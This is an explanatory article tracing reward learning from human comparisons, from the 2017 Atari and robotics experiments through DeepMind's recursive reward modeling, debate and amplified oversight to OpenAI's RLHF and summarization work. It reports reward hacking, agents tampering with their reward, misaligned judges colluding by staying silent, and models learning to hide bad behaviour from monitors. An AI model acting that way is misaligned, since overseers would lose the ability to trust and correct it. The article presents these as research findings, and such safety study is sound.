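To measure success, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent. They covered the score on the Atari screens, as well as the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also kept episodes from ending early, because a simulation that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling matters. They then compared three sources of reward: human answers, synthetic answers from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward, and the true reward.

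On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behavior that usually comes just before a high reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. The evidence is limited, though, because each human result comes from a single run and one of the researchers labeled the comparisons for two of the eight tasks.

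On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers clearly worked better than synthetic ones. The contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped the robot learn to walk. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The instruction sheet had similar rules for the other robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were to choose the clip in which its center moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The contractors were thus applying a reward that someone had already designed and written in English. The robotics results show that a neural network can learn such a rule from people's answers, but they leave open whether people can supply a goal that nobody has spelled out.

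The seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, gave mixed results. Agents trained on synthetic answers matched or came close to those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but scored lower in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on synthetic answers, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) are harsher than the paper in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, where they say that the system failed to work at all in games like Qbert and Breakout.

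The success was Enduro, a game in which the player scores by overtaking cars. An agent that acts at random almost never overtakes one, so the 2017 agent learned very little even from the true reward. The contractors gave credit for any progress toward passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers did much better. But it did only about as well as DQN, another learning algorithm, trained on the ordinary game score. Ibarz and colleagues later reached about 1,600 points with DQN and synthetic answers, whereas the 2017 algorithm had scored 0 with such answers. So the human answers made up for one algorithm's weak exploration, which is useful but not evidence that the game's own score was a bad goal.

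The team then tried goals that the tasks had no reward for. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg with another 800. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

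OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip learned from human comparisons with one trained on a reward the team wrote by hand. Writing that reward took two hours, and using comparisons took an hour less. The handwritten reward is one line of code that multiplies backward rotation by a term for height and a few other quantities. The robot trained on it did flip, but the team, who had also made the comparisons, found the result much less elegant. People can also misjudge what they see in a clip, as they did when a simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object.

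In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run took about $25 of computing and $36 of human labor, for 5,000 answers paid at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns.

### Clip length, and scores instead of comparisons

The team also removed parts of the method one at a time. When people compare single frames, they spend most of their time working out what is happening. Longer clips take less time to judge per second of video, but each one combines more events. In tests on the robotics tasks, a clip gave the reward model much more information than a single frame did, although each frame within the clip contributed less. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

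They also asked whether numerical scores would work better than comparisons. In the robotics tasks, fitting the reward model to scores worked much worse, probably because rewards vary so widely in size that the scores are hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither method was consistently better.

These scores came from a program that knew the true total for each clip. The experiment therefore shows that, on some tasks, a neural network can fit comparisons more easily than scores, even when the scores are perfect. The team used comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people give them more consistently than scores. They don't report a measurement of this.

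### Starting from demonstrations

An agent that learns only from comparisons has to find good behavior by chance before anyone can prefer it, so Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations from an expert game tester. The policy learned to imitate the tester before the cycle of acting, comparing and refitting began. They used nine Atari games, including three that are hard to explore (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). Each run used 6,800 comparisons, or a half, a quarter or a sixth of that number.

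With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where the comparisons made the agent much worse. Adding automatic comparisons, which ranked every clip from the tester above a clip from the early agent, fixed this and also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt in Breakout because the tester hadn't used the best strategy, which is to tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

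Most of these results come from synthetic answers. The table shows agents trained with all 6,800 synthetic answers plus the automatic ones, alongside the tester's average and agents trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Tester's average | Learned reward | Game's own score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
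| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in two games, Pong and Enduro. These results show that the method can outperform its demonstrator. But the standard was low in Pong, where the human tester lost on average, and in most of the other games the agent performed far worse than the tester. In Seaquest, it never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The penalty for losing the game was small, and the agent could make up for it by shooting more enemies in the time it saved.

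Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge the player must climb ladders and dodge a skull before reaching anything that scores. An untrained agent never gets that far, so a person comparing its clips has no reason to prefer one over another. More comparisons do not help, and without demonstrations the agent made no progress there or in Private Eye. A policy that has imitated the tester reaches the interesting parts of the game, where a person can tell better play from worse. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, made a significant difference. In Q*bert, demonstrations with about 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 comparisons without them.

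### When people try to help

In some runs, contractors also answered the questions. Their answers beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues had expected people to do well in the hard games, because a person can favor promising behavior long before the score changes, as the contractors had in Enduro in 2017.

Part of the problem was that between 5% and 10% of the human answers were mistakes, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest came from people trying to shape the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, though the game does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball because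 the restart offered an easy hit.

People also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The agent then got stuck in what the paper calls "reward pits," repeating the same fruitless movement, probably because the reward model receives only the last few frames of the screen. The model cannot distinguish a first visit from a repeat visit, so it rewards both, and the agent collects the same small reward indefinitely, as the dirt-dumping robot does.

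This makes the success with Ant easier to understand. Standing upright is good at every moment, so a policy that maximizes it does no harm, whereas moving toward a ladder is good only once. People judge clips one at a time, as most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study judged states, and nothing in the procedure makes them consider how the rewards will add up. They don't have to write the numbers themselves, but they can still make the mistakes that come with shaping.

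### Comparisons in robotics in 2026

Roboticists still use comparisons, but increasingly something other than a person makes them. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behavior and found this shift in the work that followed the 2017 paper. Some projects still rely on people directly. RoboArena, for example, ranks robot policies by having people compare them without knowing which is which. PEBBLE needs fewer human answers because it lets the robot practice without any reward first and rescores the robot's old experience whenever the reward model changes. To test the algorithms, B-Pref replaces people with simulated teachers that make controlled mistakes.

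Human comparisons are most natural when the goal depends on how something feels. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned a motorized hip brace by having the wearer walk with two settings and choose one. After 20 rounds, the system had chosen values for six parameters and predicted the wearer's preferences with 90.7% accuracy. Walking with the tuned brace took about 15% less energy than walking unassisted, though that figure includes the benefit of the motor itself as well as the tuning.

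For long tasks, a single overall verdict is often too vague. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves toast to a plate. In one attempt it grabs the toast with its fingers, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People cannot easily say which attempt is better overall, but they can say which is cleaner and which is more careful. The method lets people name such criteria and compare attempts on each, and it still uses the Bradley–Terry loss. In the toast task, people made 1,477 judgments on 41 named criteria across 295 pairs of attempts.

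On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. Its advantage over ordinary comparisons was less certain in one simulated task, where the success rates were 84% and 79% with overlapping margins of error.

A learned reward can also supplement a written one. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a hand-written reward for reaching a destination and adds a smaller learned term for how people like a robot to travel, which is harder to define. With the added term, the robot took shorter, smoother paths and kept a safer distance from obstacles.

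Other methods no longer ask people for the comparisons. In those that *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) takes as its starting point, a model that understands images and text compares pictures of the robot's progress, and a reward model fits its answers with the same loss as in 2017. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) generate comparisons by ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, a video of the right task above a video of the wrong one, and a video played forward above the same video with part of it in reverse. They trained a general reward model on these comparisons and on estimates of progress, using over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. With this model's rewards, a real arm improved from 20% to 85% success on a task in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% with the best competing reward model. A program can often make these comparisons from how the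 recordings were made, because they concern only whether the robot is getting the job done. It cannot work out in the same way which of two successful attempts a person would prefer.

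## DeepMind's aim: reward modeling for tasks people cannot judge alone

A contractor can tell within seconds which of two simulated robots is hopping better, but hardly anyone can tell by looking whether a long stretch of machine code is correct or whether a new gene will harm the ecosystem that receives it. Leike and colleagues wanted agents to do such hard-to-judge work too. In their 2018 agenda, they proposed learning a reward from a user's feedback, which they named *reward modeling*, and then using the resulting agents to help people judge harder work. They did not promise success, but aimed to make new systems more aligned than current ones with so little extra effort that developers would have no reason to skip it.

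### Separating the goal from the behavior

In reward modeling, one network learns from the user's feedback *what* to achieve, while a reinforcement learning agent learns *how* to achieve it. The 2017 system already worked this way, as Leike and colleagues pointed out when they announced it. The 2018 agenda uses this split to argue for the method.

A reward model gives a number to any behavior, so a designer can test it before trusting an agent trained on it. A network that only copies a person's actions has no separate part that holds the goal and could be tested this way. For nine Atari games, Leike and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the real score. The two matched well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, and badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. For a task without a score, designers can only compare the reward model with more human judgments, so any mistakes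 in those judgments make the check less reliable.

The split also lets a designer switch to a better learning algorithm without changing how people express the goal. The user, unlike a demonstrator, does not need to know which actions lead to a good result, because the agent learns that.

### Two assumptions

The agenda rests on two assumptions. One is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labeled examples. They acknowledge that networks do poorly on unfamiliar inputs and that small, deliberate changes to an input can make them err, but regard these problems as "relevant but not contradictory" to the assumption. The cat example is weaker evidence than it looks, because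 an agent that maximizes a learned reward does something close to searching for inputs that the reward model gets wrong, and a cat detector isn't normally subjected to such a search.

The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, users can train agents to do things the users could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since anyone can produce an answer and the hard part is checking it. They think the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

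### An aligned reward exists, but can anyone learn it?

Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modeling would deal with every problem that comes from giving an agent the wrong incentives. Their examples include agents that resist being switched off, cause side effects, cheat when nobody is watching, or break out of the limits on where they may act. To justify the ambition, they offer a short existence argument. Let $H$ be the set of all histories (trajectories up to some point) in which the agent behaves as the user intends. Every few steps, pay the agent

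$$r(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the history so far, } h, \text{ is in } H\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A policy that maximizes this reward will stay inside $H$, so if aligned behavior is possible, some reward function produces it. The argument assumes that $H$ is nonempty and, where outcomes are partly random, that some policy can stay inside $H$ whatever happens.

This argument answers the objection that no reward could make an agent accept an off switch. It doesn't help anyone find that reward, because the formula already contains the complete list of acceptable histories. Similarly, a lookup table that translates every Finnish sentence perfectly exists in principle, but knowing this doesn't help anyone write it. Leike and colleagues say that in practice the reward model must be large enough to represent $r$, learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and generalize correctly,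 and the trained agent must come close enough to the best policy. The $r$ in the argument also depends on the whole history, while the reward models in the Atari experiments received only the last few frames.

### Five challenges

The agenda names five things that could stop reward modeling from working on harder tasks:

1. *Amount of feedback.* Learning the right reward may take more human judgments than anyone can afford. Existing material could help, but it needs labels. Leike and colleagues estimate that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours in all, would cost around $50 million.
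2. *Feedback distribution.* A reward model is unreliable on behavior unlike any that people have judged, yet the agent needs sensible rewards for things it has never tried, so that it seeks out the good ones and avoids the bad ones.
3. *Reward hacking.* Besides exploiting errors in the reward, an agent can tamper with the process that computes it. Super Mario World, for instance, allows a player to run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score.
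4. *Unacceptable outcomes.* A simulation can start again after a disaster. Outside one, a cooking robot must learn not to use poisonous ingredients without ever having done so.
5. *The reward-result gap.* Even with a correct reward, training may stall or explore too little, and the agent ends up behaving as if it had a different goal.

Leike and colleagues called the exploitation of errors in the reward "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling." Improving the reward model would solve the problem in principle, but they did not know whether this would work in practice.

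DeepMind proposes ten possible remedies for these challenges. People can keep giving feedback while the agent trains, or judge imagined situations before they occur. A system can ask for help when its reward model is uncertain. Designers can also block some actions outright, since an agent may accept a large penalty if enough reward follows later.

Leike and colleagues leave out of their agenda what they call the "preference payload": whose preferences the agent should serve, how to trade off different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They do not deny that these questions matter, but they consider one agent and one user, and claim that the method works with any ethical view as long as somebody supplies enough feedback.

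### Training the judge's assistants

For tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided, the agenda proposes *recursive reward modeling*:

1. The user trains an agent $A_1$ with ordinary reward modeling, on work simple enough to judge directly.
2. The user trains $A_2$ on a harder task. $A_1$ helps by summarizing $A_2$'s output, looking up facts or solving smaller problems that the user hands over. The user then gives a verdict, which trains $A_2$'s reward model.
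3. In general, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate agent $A_k$.

Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. To give feedback, someone would have to read each novel in full. Collecting 5,500 comparisons, as Christiano's team did for an Atari game, would mean reading 11,000 novels, two for each comparison. So the user first trains assistants to summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, and the output of each is much shorter than a novel, so the user can judge the assistants directly. The user then relies on their reports to evaluate each new draft.

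Together, the assistants have to evaluate everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending follows from the rest of the story, the novelist agent can write any ending. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the division omits. This may catch an obvious gap, but some qualities of a novel, such as a joke in chapter 30 that depends on a line in chapter 2, do not belong to any one part. The agenda also offers no way to tell in advance which tasks can be fully evaluated in parts.

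### The analogy with alternating quantifiers

Leike and colleagues also support the recursion with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. They took the analogy from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who introduced it earlier in 2018 in a paper on debate between AI systems.

In ordinary reward modeling, the agent proposes a behavior $x$ and the user checks it. This resembles solving $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$, "there is an $x$ that passes the test $\varphi$." A standard example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking a proposed trip is quick. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which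 Leike and colleagues count as support for their assumption that evaluating is often easier than producing.

One level of recursion corresponds to

$$\exists x\,\forall y.\ \varphi(x,y)$$

One example is the claim that there is a contract $x$ that survives every objection $y$. A user checking this claim alone would have to go through every possible objection. Instead, $A_2$ drafts the contract, $A_1$ looks for the most damaging objection, and the user considers only that one. Each further level adds another quantifier, as when a chess player looks for a move that wins against any reply. Nearly every statement that mathematicians care about needs only finitely many quantifiers, so Leike and colleagues suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

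If the user applies the test without error and each agent finds the best possible $x$ or $y$, the user can quickly reach correct verdicts on questions far too large to check alone. Neither condition is safe to assume. If $A_1$ misses the one damaging objection, the user approves a bad contract. Users also make mistakes, and it is unclear what $\varphi$ would be for a novel. Complexity theory also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so even if P and NP differ, evaluation may not be easy for the work people want done. The analogy therefore shows how much recursion could achieve with ideal players, but gives no reason to think that training will produce them.

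### Do the errors accumulate?

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ turn into larger ones in $A_k$. Suppose the user reaches the right verdict 95% of the time at each level, and one wrong verdict makes every level above it wrong too. Then all ten levels of a ten-level chain are right only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. If the user instead follows the majority of three independent assistants, each right 95% of the time, each level is right 99.3% of the time and all ten about 93%. Leike and colleagues mention ensembles of this kind as one way to dampen errors. But they also suggest that the agents might be copies of a single model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them would help little.

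If errors stay bounded, they write, one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. The base case is that $A_1$ is aligned, and the inductive step is that an aligned $A_{k-1}$ yields an aligned $A_k$. But "aligned" here means "aligned enough," and a little alignment can be lost at every step.

### Judging behavior before it happens

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, took up the idea of feedback on imagined situations. The work came from Berkeley and DeepMind, and Leike was one of the team. Their method, ReQueST, first lets an agent act at random and learns a model of how the environment responds. It then composes imaginary runs $\tau$ by maximizing

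$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful the user's answer would be, $p$ is the probability of the run under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the run must be. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

Each round uses four versions of $J$ to pick out four runs: one on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, one with high predicted reward, one with low predicted reward, and one unlike any the user has seen. The high-reward run shows how an agent would exploit the current reward model, so the user can correct the model's error before any agent trains on the model.

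In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started next to the goal in training but beyond the trap in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The team also tried asking about real runs from the training environment, as in the 2017 method. Those runs rarely went near the trap, so the reward model recognized none of the unsafe states, and the agent got caught in the trap 75% of the time.

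Reddy and colleagues describe this task as a sanity check, designed so that unrealistic queries should work best. But in a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when its imaginary runs had to follow the learned model of the car. A program supplied all the labels, so the experiments did not test whether people can make sense of imaginary runs, a concern Leike and colleagues had raised in 2018. Random exploration can also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues reply that one environment model can be reused for many later tasks, so the exploration need not be repeated for each one.

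### Sparrow

By 2022, DeepMind was applying reward modeling to conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described Sparrow, a chatbot built on a language model with 70 billion parameters and given 23 rules to follow, such as not giving financial advice and not making threats. People chose the best of several replies, and their choices trained reward models to predict which replies people prefer. People were also each given a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether it had. These records trained a separate model to predict violations. DeepMind then used the scores from both kinds of model to train Sparrow by reinforcement learning, and people judged the improved chatbot in the next round.

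Sparrow could also search the web and show an excerpt beside its reply, so people could check a claim without doing their own research. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Glaese and colleagues divided the evaluation into rules by hand, and they warn that their set is not complete. They asked raters to consider at most five rules at once, because a person cannot keep many more in mind. They also found that training could make some social biases worse even as Sparrow followed its rules better. These biases show up across many conversations, so a rater judging one conversation at a time will miss them.

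Glaese and colleagues chose dialogue partly to prepare for using it to supervise other systems. They illustrate this with their own discussion of a conversation in which a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher complained that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it hadn't, and the first researcher decided that the conversation was good. Then another noticed that Sparrow had called itself "clearly not a male" without making clear that it has no gender. If specialists need several turns to judge a short chat, people will need help judging anything harder, and Glaese and colleagues expect that capable chatbots could provide it. Sparrow itself only showed evidence and did not help anyone train a successor.

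### Amplified oversight in 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan of Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind) for systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its term for methods that help people judge such systems is *amplified oversight*. The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect.

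Shah and colleagues give recursive reward modeling only a few sentences in the paper, and they name choosing simpler problems for training the helpers as its main difficulty. They plan to concentrate on *debate*, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a person decides which is right. For a contract of several thousand pages, a debater would direct the judge to the few lines that matter. This departs less from the 2018 agenda than it seems to, since that agenda had already suggested that the agents might be copies of one model playing against each other.

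They prefer debate because researchers can study it mathematically before superhuman systems exist. Debate works only if it is harder to lie without being exposed than to refute a lie. A dishonest debater might break a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, without either debater knowing which one. The honest debater then cannot show the judge where the error is. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes with conditions under which recursive debate stays sound.

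People remain part of the process, and the kind of help a system gives them affects how well they judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports fact-checking experiments in which people relied too heavily on an assistant that showed its verdict and explanation. They judged better when the assistant showed only search results and evidence.

### What remains of the 2018 plan

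The 2025 approach still relies on the assumption that judging is easier than doing, and still uses AI systems to make judging even easier. In 2018 the reward model was supposed to capture the user's intentions. Shah and colleagues give it a smaller role, as an approximation to oversight that takes fewer resources than the full process, and note that developers can now often prompt a language model to do the scoring instead. They still want models that express uncertainty, so that people can judge the most informative cases, and they list further training after deployment among the ways to correct rare failures.

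Shah and colleagues also keep something like the chain of agents. They suggest using the previous generation of AI, already aligned, to judge the next one. They worry that a misaligned judge might collude with the system it is judging by staying silent. But to protect a particular bad behavior, it would have to stay silent almost every time, since flagging even half the cases would probably be enough to train the behavior away. Developers can therefore look for collusion by giving the judge invented examples of bad behavior.

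DeepMind has given up the hope that a correct reward would be enough. Amplified oversight addresses flaws in the reward, but a system may also learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Shah and colleagues therefore add monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defense, which treats the model as a possibly hostile insider. They also caution against training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because it might learn to hide bad behavior rather than stop it.

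Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 paper is still the best account of the safety team's overall vision, though the team now focuses more on getting methods into production. Google's plans for agents in the Chrome browser include an "Alignment critic" that vetoes actions that do not fit the user's intent, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no finish line in responsible AI'*. This safeguard resembles the blocking of actions in the 2018 agenda.

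The technical plan also does not address whose preferences count. Shah and colleagues assume that the designers already have a policy in mind for how the system should behave, and define the technical task as making the system follow it.

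## OpenAI's aim: language models trained on human preferences

In 2017, OpenAI's safety team announced the comparison experiments it had run with DeepMind. OpenAI hoped that learning rewards would remove the need for people to write goal functions, since even a slightly wrong one can be dangerous. A good summary or a helpful answer, like the backflip, is easier to judge than to specify, and by 2019 OpenAI was applying the method to text.

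In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues argued that reward learning needed language to become practical and safe. Outside simulations, people who want to give a machine a complex goal will probably have to use words, which express ideas about values well. A machine that can use language can also explain things to the people who judge it. Debate and recursive reward modeling both depend on such explanations, and OpenAI later trained models to write critiques that help raters find mistakes. In the 2019 experiments, people only picked the text they liked best, and the models did not explain anything to them.

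### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Its initial training on internet text teaches it what people tend to write, which is often not what a user wants. For example, a model given a question may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on web pages.

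To use reinforcement learning, OpenAI treats the language model as a policy. The prompt $x$ is the situation, each token is an action, and the finished answer $y$ is the trajectory. The policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ in reply to $x$. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models:

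1. *Supervised examples.* People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to predict them. This is behavior cloning.
2. *Ranked answers.* The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them.
3. *Reward model.* A second network trains on the rankings, with the Bradley–Terry loss. It typically starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.
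4. *Policy training.* The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person judges these answers.

This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers can repeat the last three steps with answers from the improved model, though most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between answers from models that had only been through the first step.

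*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains why training on supervised examples is not enough. Imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also teaches the model to copy the bad examples along with the good ones. A person who compares two answers can mark down an invented fact and ignore a different synonym.

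The supervised step also makes the later steps easier, as demonstrations did in Montezuma's Revenge, because a policy that produced random tokens would never give people a reason to prefer one output over another.

### The KL penalty

In the last step, the policy does not simply maximize the learned reward. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

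Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one from the supervised step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the answers the policy generates. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy produces more answers that the starting model would rarely give. The designer chooses $\beta$, which sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

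Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model writes a vague answer, A, 80% of the time and a clear answer, B, 20% of the time. The reward model gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Policy | Chance of B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best policy | 65% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
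| Always B | 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Always writing the better answer scores about the same as not training at all. The best policy lies in between, and there is a formula for it:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, B's factor is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which raises its weight from 0.2 to 1.48. A's weight stays at 0.8, so B's new probability is 65%. If $\beta$ were 0.2, it would be 97%.

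Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, so the policy doesn't settle on a single answer, and it keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The penalty was also part of the goal in some of the 2019 experiments, where Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

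In one test, the policy had to continue passages from novels, and its reward came from a program that had learned to recognize positive product reviews. Without the penalty, the policy continued a sentence about a woman's love for a man with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the program evidently scored as very positive.

The penalty does not fully protect against errors in the reward model. Suppose that the reward model in the two-answer example mistakenly gives a reward of 5 to a line of nonsense that the starting model would write once in a million times. The best policy writes the nonsense about 1% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.5, and almost every time with $\beta$ at 0.2. The penalty makes errors in the reward harder to exploit, but it does not correct them, and the best policy will still exploit a large enough error. Training usually stops before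 it reaches the best policy, which also limits the damage. Later experiments measured how much true quality falls as a policy moves further from its starting model.

### 2019: happy stories and copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a novel, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labelers chose the best of four outputs at a time. The team had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale in different ways, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

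On the style tasks, 5,000 judgments were enough. Labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description, and collecting 20,000 judgments brought no clear improvement. They also preferred the happy model, 77% to 23%, to one trained with the product-review program as its reward. This is good evidence for OpenAI's aim, because an engineer might otherwise have used a program that detects positive sentiment as the reward. The program had learned to recognize positive reviews, which differ from happy fiction.

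Summaries went less well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a model trained on 60,000 judgments to those written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but the model mostly copied. On news, 98% of its sentences came straight from the article, though it skipped irrelevant introductions. Labelers slightly preferred summaries made by simply copying the first three sentences.

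Copying kept the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of news articles, 29 made only claims that the article supported, compared with 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labelers took a shortcut by checking whether a sentence appeared in the article, which is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

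So the method had learned what the labelers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted. The instructions to the labelers had left something out, as a hand-written reward can.

During the project, a change to the code also accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text that people would like least. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest that any labeler should have been able to stop the run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

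The accident shows how much the reward model had learned about what people dislike, since an optimizer could use it to find maximally bad text. It also shows that the KL penalty can keep text fluent without preventing it from being bad, because the penalty does not depend on whether the reward is higher for good or bad text.

### 2020: better labels, better summaries

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries and treated the labelers' misunderstanding as the main problem. In 2019 the team had collected judgments while the policy trained, which left little time to check them. Now it sent labelers large batches of comparisons and retrained its models between batches. It also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, about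 as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The team collected 64,832 comparisons and used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. It measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a post to the one written by the person who posted it. People preferred the smaller model's summaries 61% of the time after it was trained on human feedback, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

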